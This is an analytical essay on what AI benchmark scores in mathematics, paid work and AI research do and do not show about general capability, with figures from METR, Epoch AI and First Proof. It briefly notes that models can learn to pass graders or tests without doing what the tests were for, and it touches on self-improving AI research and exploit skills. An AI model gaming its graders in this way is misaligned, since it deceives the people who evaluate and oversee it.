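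| Model | AIME 2025 | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 24.3% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 25.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78.0% | 47.6% | – |

Claude Opus 4.1 was the weakest of the four at contest mathematics but the best on GDPval. Grok 4 could solve over 90% of the contest problems but completed only five of the 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5 completed four of those projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro two, so the differences are too small to rank the models on that index.

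The two measures of paid work give very different impressions, mostly because the tasks differ. GDPval tasks are fairly well scoped. They come with written instructions and the necessary files, and the output is usually something like a report or a spreadsheet. Many of the freelance projects require a finished video, game or 3D design, which a model that reasons well may still be unable to produce.

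GDPval scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.75% on the Remote Labor Index, or nine projects. It also scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so its scores were low in both freelance work and advanced mathematics.

Models from the second half of 2026 are a better test because they are very good at advanced mathematics. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, has collected many of their scores. The table adds The Decoder's figure for Fable 5 in mathematics. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests models on command-line tasks, and the Artificial Analysis index combines results on agentic work, coding and reasoning.

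| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 57.7% | 61.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 42.0% | 62.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 55.8% | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73% | 52.3% | 63.1 |

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are equally good at these mathematics problems, but Fable 5.1 scores almost 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench. Opus 5 is 15 points behind Fable 5 in mathematics but 10 points ahead on Terminal-Bench. The developers and testers used different settings, so small differences mean little, and four models can't establish a correlation. Even so, a mathematics score seems to be a poor guide to which of the best models will do other work better.

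OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the best available for professional work, science and software. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found more mixed results on its AA-Briefcase benchmark, which simulates projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Astra rated about 90 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the chess formula usually used for such ratings, Astra would win about 63% of comparisons with Sol. Its analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse.

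Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. The rate was 92% for Sol and 51% for Astra, which is a big improvement but still too high for professional work such as accounting.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds on half of the tasks. A model with a ten-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so the horizon doesn't show that it can work unsupervised for ten hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, but its horizon at an 80% success rate was only about 15 minutes.

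Time horizons vary greatly by type of work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated that the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in contest mathematics, science questions and software. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer with a mouse and on-screen menus.

If horizons double every four months, a fortyfold gap equals about 21 months of progress and a hundredfold gap about 27 months. On that assumption, AI was about two years behind at using a screen. This is only a rough guide, because METR had to estimate human times for many of the tasks and combine benchmarks that other people had designed for different purposes.

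METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

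That last finding suggests that progress isn't limited to fields with checkable answers. But the 27-hour figure applies only to tasks that have such answers, so we can't assume the same time horizon for negotiating a contract or managing a building project.

### What productivity statistics can show

If AI were already doing a large share of paid work, output per hour of human work should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses, excluding farms, was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is near the bottom of its range over the past two years and close to the average since 1947.

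In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3% so far, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. Much of the spending goes on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". His estimates mostly measure investment and spending, and building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether or not the models it will run are any good.

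These numbers don't measure capability directly, because a company gains nothing from AI it doesn't use. The share of working time that AI saves is roughly:

time saved = share of work AI can do × share of that work where people use it × saving when they do

Suppose AI can do 40% of work, people use it for 5% of that, and it halves the time needed. It saves 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1% of all working time. If AI can do 80% of work but people use it for only 2.5% of that, it also saves 1%. The productivity figures would be the same, although the second system can do twice as much of the work.

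Companies are often slow to use a new technology. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and didn't reach half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David argued in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) that the full benefits came only after owners redesigned their factories. One steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners had to arrange the machines around it, but once each machine had its own motor, they could arrange them to suit the work.

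Using AI for accounts or legal work may require similar changes, such as organising records and deciding who checks the output and who is responsible for mistakes. The most capable systems are also too new to have had much effect. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, near the end of the quarter the productivity figures cover.

The figures put some limit on how much work AI has taken over. If it had replaced a fifth of all working hours while output stayed the same, output per hour would have risen by 25%.

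## Does success in mathematics predict success in AI research and other checkable fields?

AI research employs very few people, but it determines how good AI becomes at everything else. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 13 November 2026) argues that AI's success in mathematics previews what will happen in AI research. Patel thinks AI is at most a couple of years away from matching the best human AI researchers, and that by 2030 it will match the best experts in every field. Earlier in 2026, he would have guessed that this was the better part of a decade away.

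His argument has five steps:

1. AI is extremely good at well-scoped problems with checkable answers. In 2023 it couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium problem.
2. AI did this without showing that it can ask powerful questions or open new fields, as Ord had pointed out.
3. Mathematicians value new concepts more than answers to a long list of conjectures, so this ability is worth relatively little to them.
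4. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and care little about theory for its own sake. The same ability is therefore worth a great deal to them.
5. Better training methods tend to improve models at many things at once, so automating AI research would soon produce AI that is good at other work too.

Patel's view differs from the harder-to-easier inference. He thinks today's AI is still worse than people at almost everything, including editing his videos, and he expects general ability to come later, as a product of AI research.

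A training method can be worth far more than a theorem. If a company spends $1 billion a year on training, a method that makes training 1% more efficient saves it $10 million a year. If an AI agent can think of an idea and test it for $1,000, the search pays for itself when more than 1 in 10,000 ideas work. The theorem in the earlier example was worth $1,420 to its discoverer, so at $300 per attempt a profit-seeking buyer would need a success rate above 21%. The company can also keep its method secret and go on using it, which is rarely worth doing with a pure theorem.

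New concepts are hard to reward because nobody can test them quickly. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Patel and Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discuss group theory, the study of symmetry. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that equations of the fifth degree have no general formula. A few years later, Galois's work on the same problem led to group theory. The French academy rejected his papers, and mathematicians took about a century to agree that his idea was good. Under a test that checked only whether the impossibility was proved, Galois would have earned no credit for the new field.

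Patel's example from AI is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. It relies on attention, a technique that lets a model draw directly on any part of a text instead of reading it in order. Many researchers already knew about attention, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel concludes that AI research has many discoveries that anyone with enough persistence and broad enough knowledge could make.

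Hindsight makes this example look easier than it was. Douglas already knows that attention was the idea to build on, which in Gowers's terms is the most valuable hint. A researcher in 2015 had to pick attention out from hundreds of other promising ideas.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Patel also relies on evidence that AI is already accelerating AI research, but much of the published data measures only how much AI the companies use. According to Patel, the top 10% of OpenAI researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* also values this usage at public prices, so OpenAI's real costs are probably lower. The figures also don't show what the agents achieved.

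OpenAI also ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. This figure measures running time, not discoveries (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). An agent that makes no progress for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that finds a better training method.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, and that people still set the research priorities. The company says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though it doesn't always succeed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, complete 46% of research tasks lasting two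 to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). So performance is uneven even within AI research, where nearly all the work happens on computers.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. In August Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how people and AI had done them, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. That model rated none of the work as fully autonomous.

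Even if Claude's ratings of its own contribution are accurate, its doing 26% of the work needn't speed up research much. If those tasks used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to measure the speed of progress. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on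 well-specified tasks as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR offers two explanations, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

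METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but it has no decisive evidence about how much AI contributed, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the answer.

Outsiders can't check this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, which at least supports Patel's view that research results are worth a lot to AI companies.

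A small experiment gives cleaner evidence about a single task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be explained by better researchers choosing the better model. But running time is among the easiest things to measure in AI research, and the experiment doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

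### Choosing what to measure

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hardest part. Before AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that captures what people want and that the AI can't raise by cheating, and supply the data and training tasks. Wu thinks turning vague aims into precise measures is most of the work of building general AI.

Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, starting with loss on held-out text, which is text the model hasn't trained on. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the actual next token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this loss over the held-out text. A model that always gives the right token a 20% chance has a loss of 1.61, and one that always gives it 25% has a loss of 1.39. A computer can calculate the loss immediately, and the measure is difficult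 to cheat if the text is new to the model.

He suggests other measures that don't depend on any particular way of building AI, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a system trained only on text written before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argues that real improvements show up on many measures. The transformer's inventors wanted better translation, but their design was also good at predicting text and generating images.

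This reply is strong for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but weaker for the later stages, in which developers train it to be helpful, honest or good at a particular job. No formula measures those qualities as well as loss measures prediction, and a model can learn to produce whatever its human or automated graders reward.

Even a good measure can mislead people when they test thousands of ideas. Suppose researchers try 1,000 changes to a training method, none of which makes a real difference, and chance moves each result by about 0.1%. The best of the 1,000 will typically look about 0.3% better than the original. Researchers can catch this by repeating the test, but that uses more computing. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because a false proof doesn't pass by luck.

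Patel replies that machine-learning researchers can do most of the work on data without being experts in anything else. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. But Patel and Han studied public collections of text, which contain little about how a particular firm keeps its accounts.

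### Experiments need computing power and time

Mathematicians can test most ideas by thinking about them, and AI companies can buy enormous amounts of thinking. In *Noam Brown* (2026), Patel estimates that OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of about 4,000 years of full-time human thought on the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four days.

In AI research, 10,000 agents with 10,000 ideas also need chips to test them. If a small test takes eight chips for a day, and each chip costs $3 an hour, one test costs $576. Testing every idea on the same day would take 80,000 chips and cost $5.76 million. Training a full-size model might take 10,000 chips for 60 days and cost about $43 million, and adding more agents wouldn't shorten the training.

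Small tests can also give the wrong answer. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Researchers who tried it only on small models might discard it. Davidson guesses that the effect on overall progress is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress at larger scales every few months.

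In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic report, calculated how much these limits matter. A model's capability depends on how much computing goes into training and how efficiently the training uses it. Suppose each normally contributes one point of progress a year. If computing still contributes one point, doubling the total from two points to four requires three points from efficiency, which must therefore improve three times as fast.

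Improving efficiency takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two are equally important:

rate of improvement = √(labour × computing for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten times today because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as 12 in informal polls, though METR gave these little weight.

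On these figures, making researchers ten times as productive only doubles the speed of progress. Anthropic seems to have doubled its speed despite such severe limits, which helps Patel's case. But the calculation depends heavily on the square root. If labour mattered only a third as much as experiments, tripling the rate would take 3⁴ = 81 times the labour. Nobody at Anthropic reported anything like that, so AI would then have to account for less of the speedup.

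METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

### Why Ege Erdil expects a longer wait

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, predicted AI's early success in mathematics but doubts that an explosion in AI research will soon follow. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. In his summary, Patel puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% before 2029 for an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, puts the chance at more than 50%.

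They disagree mainly about whether software can keep improving itself when the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI would find more efficient methods, which would make the AI better still. An explosion requires this loop to continue through many orders of magnitude, perhaps packing ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence isn't strong enough to expect that.

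An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose AI takes six months to double the efficiency of its own research. The next doubling is harder to find, but the AI searching for it is better. If each doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 19 months and make research a thousand times as efficient. If each takes 20% longer, the same ten doublings take 13 years.

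One year of faster progress at Anthropic could be the start of a loop or a single jump that fades as the easy ideas run out. Anthropic's computing supply also kept growing during that year, so its experience doesn't show what AI can do with a fixed supply.

Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after. Without an explosion, progress would depend more on building chips and collecting data, which takes years. The date also fits his earlier expectation that AI would take over the work of plumbers and surgeons later than most office work. He still expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest shop for computer games, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

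### Checking answers in physics and biology

Theoretical physics is close to mathematics because much of it consists of long calculations from stated assumptions. But checking these calculations usually takes more work than running a proof through Lean. A new calculation has no published answer to compare with, so a physicist has to repeat it or test the result against special cases where the answer is known. Even a correct calculation doesn't show that the theory behind it describes nature. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but it wasn't found in a collider until 2012.

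In protein design, a biologist who wants a protein that attaches to a particular target, such as part of a virus, has to make candidates in a laboratory and measure whether they bind. Most may fail, but the biologist needs only one that works. If each design independently has a 10% chance of binding, a batch of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one that does. But binding is only an early step towards a medicine, which also has to be safe, reach the right part of the body and help patients. Finding that out takes years of trials.

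The costs in this table are rough guesses, except for the training runs, which use the prices above:

| What someone checks | Cost of one check | Time | Checks for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | 1 cent | Seconds to minutes | 100 million |
| A month-end account | $30 | Half an hour | 33,000 |
| Whether a protein binds its target | $200 | Two weeks | 5,000 |
| A physics calculation, by repeating it | $400 | A day | 2,500 |
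| A training idea, on a small model | $576 | A day | 1,700 |
| A training idea, on a full-size model | $43 million | Two months | 0 |

AI can also succeed in a checkable field without being good at mathematics. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, more than four years before any AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. AlphaFold had learned from shapes that biologists had measured, and it couldn't prove theorems. So when AI does well in two checkable fields, one skill didn't necessarily produce the other.

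### What a field has to share with mathematics

The table shows that Patel's argument depends on the cost of checking relative to the value of a success, not on the cost alone. An account costs less to check than a training idea, but the argument applies much better to training ideas. A company can afford to test 10,000 training ideas to find one worth $10 million. A correct account saves about four hours of a bookkeeper's time, so nobody would check even 100 bad ones to get it.

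The problem also has to be fully specified before the work starts, and the solver must be able to get everything they need from written material or experiments. Physics calculations meet this condition, as do many AI training problems once somebody has chosen a measure of success, but much office work does not.

Passing the check also has to be close to what people want. In cryptography it often is, which is why the lattice results mattered as soon as they came out. In protein design, binding is a useful sign but far from a cure. AI research is somewhere in between, since lower loss usually comes with a better model but doesn't guarantee an honest or helpful one. Wu's objection is strongest here, and it becomes more serious as AI gets better at passing a test without doing what the test was for.

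Finally, failure has to be harmless. A Lean checker can reject a million bad proofs without hurting anyone, and a failed training run wastes only money. A surgeon can't try 20 operations on a patient and keep the best one, and a company negotiating a merger usually gets one attempt. Success in mathematics is a reasonable predictor of success in AI research and theoretical calculations, a weaker one for the early stages of drug discovery, and a poor one for surgery or negotiation.

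## What may be concluded from a mathematics benchmark result?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it announced a 98% score on a mathematics benchmark alongside claims about science, software and professional work. To get from a mathematics score to the conclusion that a model is generally capable, a reader has to accept four claims:

1. The score is sound, so the official answers are right and the model hadn't already seen them.
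2. The score reflects mathematical ability, and not just skill at one type of question.
3. That ability extends to other tasks.
4. Those tasks matter for whatever the reader wants to know.

Someone who is 80% sure of each claim, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only 0.8⁴ = 41% sure of all four.

Psychologists have long dealt with this problem, because they can't measure intelligence or anxiety directly. They ask about a test's construct validity, which is how well it measures what it is said to measure. A written driving test is a good measure of whether people know the rules of the road, but a poor one of whether they can park. Likewise, a mathematics benchmark can be good evidence of mathematical ability and still be poor evidence of anything else.

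### How carefully do researchers check validity?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, from papers at leading AI conferences up to 2024. These are some of their findings:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measured that | 53.4% |
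| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or gave margins of error | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, which is a particular problem for words like "reasoning". At least 27% of the benchmarks used questions partly because they were easy to obtain. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and it predates most of the research-level mathematics tests of 2026.

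Bean and colleagues examine in detail GSM8K, a benchmark of word problems for schoolchildren that OpenAI released in 2021. Its creators wrote that the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. If one model understands 90% of the questions and reasons correctly on 70% of those, while another understands 70% and reasons correctly on 90% of those, both score 63%, and it's impossible to tell from the score which reasons better. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each skill separately. They consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but want more clarity from people who treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

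The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. The AIME contest doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on these problems therefore doesn't predict how the model would do with larger numbers.

### Wrong answers, leaked questions and lucky runs

Hard questions are difficult to mark correctly. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If all those errors had made the official answers wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% before the update.

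Leaked questions raise scores. Models did much worse on a new set of questions similar to GSM8K's, probably because the original questions were in their training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem alone shifted scores drastically. Such a change should not affect a model that has learned the arithmetic.

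A company can also get a good score by running a test many times and publishing the best result. A model with an even chance of solving each of ten problems will solve five on average, and has about a 5% chance of solving eight or more in a single run. But if the company runs the test 20 times, there is a 68% chance that at least one run will reach eight.

### The Leiden Declaration and the case for mathematics

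Many mathematicians object to the way AI companies use their subject. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a conference of about 60 researchers at Leiden University. It criticizes companies for announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without the information other mathematicians need to evaluate them. According to the declaration, this exaggerates the role of the tools, hides earlier human work, and misleads the public by presenting particular mathematical tasks as measures of general reasoning.

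The Leiden Declaration also points out that companies training models on computer-checked proofs often assume that skill at proving theorems will extend to reasoning in general. The declaration offers no evidence against this assumption, which is the third claim in the chain. It also describes AI as of May 2026, before any AI had solved a Millennium problem. Experiments that trained models only on mathematics have found some transfer, though the amount varied a lot with the model and the method.

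The best reply is that mathematics makes the first two claims easier to test than almost any other subject. Epoch AI argues that few fields test AI reasoning as clearly, because computers can verify the answers and the hardest problems reach the limits of human knowledge. Benchmarks need new problems because models soon solve most of the old ones. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* gives the example of MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions. The best models scored about 5% when it came out in 2021, and OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% in 2024. Mathematicians can keep supplying harder problems, including unsolved ones whose solutions a model can't have memorised.

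An AI system may find a published solution that people have overlooked. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten of Erdős's problems that a well-known website listed as open but that mathematicians had already solved in print. In another project, an AI system screened 700 conjectures from the same website and human experts evaluated what it found. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading the resulting figure of 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

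Even new solutions usually build on published techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from copying a known answer to combining known methods in a new way, as much ordinary research does. It can be hard to judge where a given proof lies on that range.

All this makes mathematics a good test of mathematical reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model that does well in mathematics will also do well in bookkeeping or law. The Leiden drafters are right to call that an assumption. Kearns's own results are another reason for caution, because he found that the general ability researchers extract from benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. A mathematics score might then predict office work only because larger models do better at both. The prediction could fail badly for a small model trained mostly on mathematics.

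### 372 out of how many?

The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October gave solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The success rate depends on what counts as a success. These figures use the percentages that Leech and colleagues reported four days after the release:

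| What counts as success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or some progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, according to OpenAI | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

If three companies each announce 372 results after trying 400, 4,000 and 40,000 problems, their success rates are 93%, 9.3% and 0.93%. All three have shown that AI can solve some open problems, which Epoch AI calls an "existence proof". A single success is enough to show this, however many attempts failed. But the success rate matters a great deal to someone with one particular problem to solve, who would be wise to hire the first company and expect little from the last.

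Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that AI companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call the result "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI's October release gave a denominator, which its August release had not, but it included the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs.

A denominator can also mislead, because it depends on which problems were chosen. If OpenAI had left out 2,000 problems that the model could not solve, the success rate would have doubled from 9.3% to 18.6% without any change in the model. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had previously announced a rate of 45%. The earlier problems may have been easier, so the drop doesn't show that the model got worse.

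A result also depends on how much effort went into it. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. More attempts would probably have solved more of the 4,000. The most striking result was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the error in estimating the number of primes up to x is at most roughly x^(7/8) instead of √x. It didn't come from this standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more computing than the others. It therefore shows what the model can do with a lot of computing, but little about what a typical attempt achieves.

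OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Some of the results also depend on others. One paper shows that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either would undermine it.

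In *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths*, the economist Gans (2026) points out that the agents did only the middle part of the work. Mathematicians had already posed the problems, and people still have to confirm that each theorem answers the original question. He compares this to using a chatbot to write a letter, where a person still decides what the letter is for and whether to send it. So even a perfect success rate on the 4,000 problems would leave part of a mathematician's job untested.

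### Tests with the problems fixed in advance

Independent testers avoid many of these difficulties by choosing the problems and the rules before anyone sees the results. First Proof, the project behind the ten research questions of February 2026, uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes the rules for its October test. Each system got one attempt at each of ten problems, without human help, and about 30 experts marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. A wrong answer could lose marks and so score worse than no answer.

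First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven of the ten problems for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that combines Astra with Claude and Gemini models, solved nine for $1,888, so its two extra solutions cost about $926 each. A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, solved none and cost about $2,000. Only four of Astra's ten answers adequately credited earlier work.

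In the previous round, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems and the best system six or seven. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that one solution used a strategy the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to carry out. That ability is useful, but it may reflect stamina more than insight, and a score doesn't separate the two. With only ten problems, a system that solves seven could also plausibly have a long-run success rate anywhere from 40% to 90% on problems of this kind.

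FrontierMath includes several quite different tests. The table compares two of them with First Proof, using scores for versions of the same model:

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Answer research-level questions with known answers | 98% |
| First Proof, third batch | Prove ten unpublished results, each with a human proof of up to 12 pages | 70% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Settle 68 open conjectures in Lean, for up to $300 each | 3% |

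Astra's score on research-level mathematics can be almost perfect or close to zero, depending on the problems, the budget and the form of the answer, so neither result alone fairly summarizes its mathematical ability. The 3% is also a poor guide to what AI can do with more resources. By late October, humans or machines had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's list.

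Requiring Lean makes the marking reliable, but Burnham acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that it also makes the task harder. A model might find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI left Lean out of FrontierMath: Open Problems, its benchmark of unsolved problems, partly to keep these two skills separate. But the custom programs it uses instead can test only some kinds of solution, such as an object with certain properties. This excludes many important questions, and AI may be especially good at the kinds that remain. Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of the benchmark's problems have no solution its programs could accept, so even a perfect system might score as little as 60%. It doesn't publish percentage scores for this benchmark.

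Funding from AI companies could also influence the tests. OpenAI paid for the creation of the original FrontierMath problems, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have donated to First Proof. First Proof publishes its problems, the AI systems' answers and the referees' reports, so outsiders can check the marking.

### Which tasks should count the most?

People often combine scores from different subjects into one number, which requires deciding how much each subject counts. If model A scores 90% in mathematics and 40% in office work, while model B scores 60% in both, the weights determine which model gets the higher combined score.

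| | Mathematics | Office work | Weights of 80 and 20 | Weights of 1 and 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 80 | 40.5 |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60 | 60 |

Weights of 80 and 20 reflect difficulty, so they are useful to a mathematician with an open problem, who would want to know which model can do more of the hardest intellectual work. To compare how much of the work that employers pay for each model can do, weights of 1 and 99 are more suitable because they reflect wages. A weight of 1 for mathematics is, if anything, too high, since advanced mathematics takes up perhaps 0.5% of all working time.

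If w is the fraction of the weight given to mathematics, model A leads when 90w + 40(1 − w) > 60, or w > 0.4. Two people can therefore agree on every score and still disagree about which model is better. Saying what they want the model for would settle the argument faster than running more tests.

This affects the fourth claim in the chain. A company that needs help with its accounts should ignore both averages and look at a test of accounting. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are closer to such a test than any mathematics benchmark is, but they also cover many jobs the company doesn't need done.

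### Small economic effects don't prove weak ability

Conversely, AI's small effect on the economy does not show that its abilities are weak. Companies may not yet be using what AI can do, and a theorem earns almost nothing whoever proves it. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, had no visible effect on GDP in 1995, but this was not evidence that he lacked ability.

Another flaw in wage weights is that a task's weight shrinks as AI takes it over. Suppose employers spend 2% of all wages on bookkeeping, and an AI system then does all of it for a twentieth of the price. Spending on bookkeeping falls to about 0.1% of the old total. An index based on current spending would then give bookkeeping almost no weight, even though AI could do all of it.

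Wage-weighted indexes can also hide dangerous skills that few people are paid for. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting weaknesses in software. Suppose 20,000 of America's 170 million workers do this for a living and earn twice the average wage. Their pay would be about 0.02% of all wages. A model that went from 0% to 100% at this work would gain only 0.02 points on the index, although criminals could use copies of it to attack thousands of companies at once.

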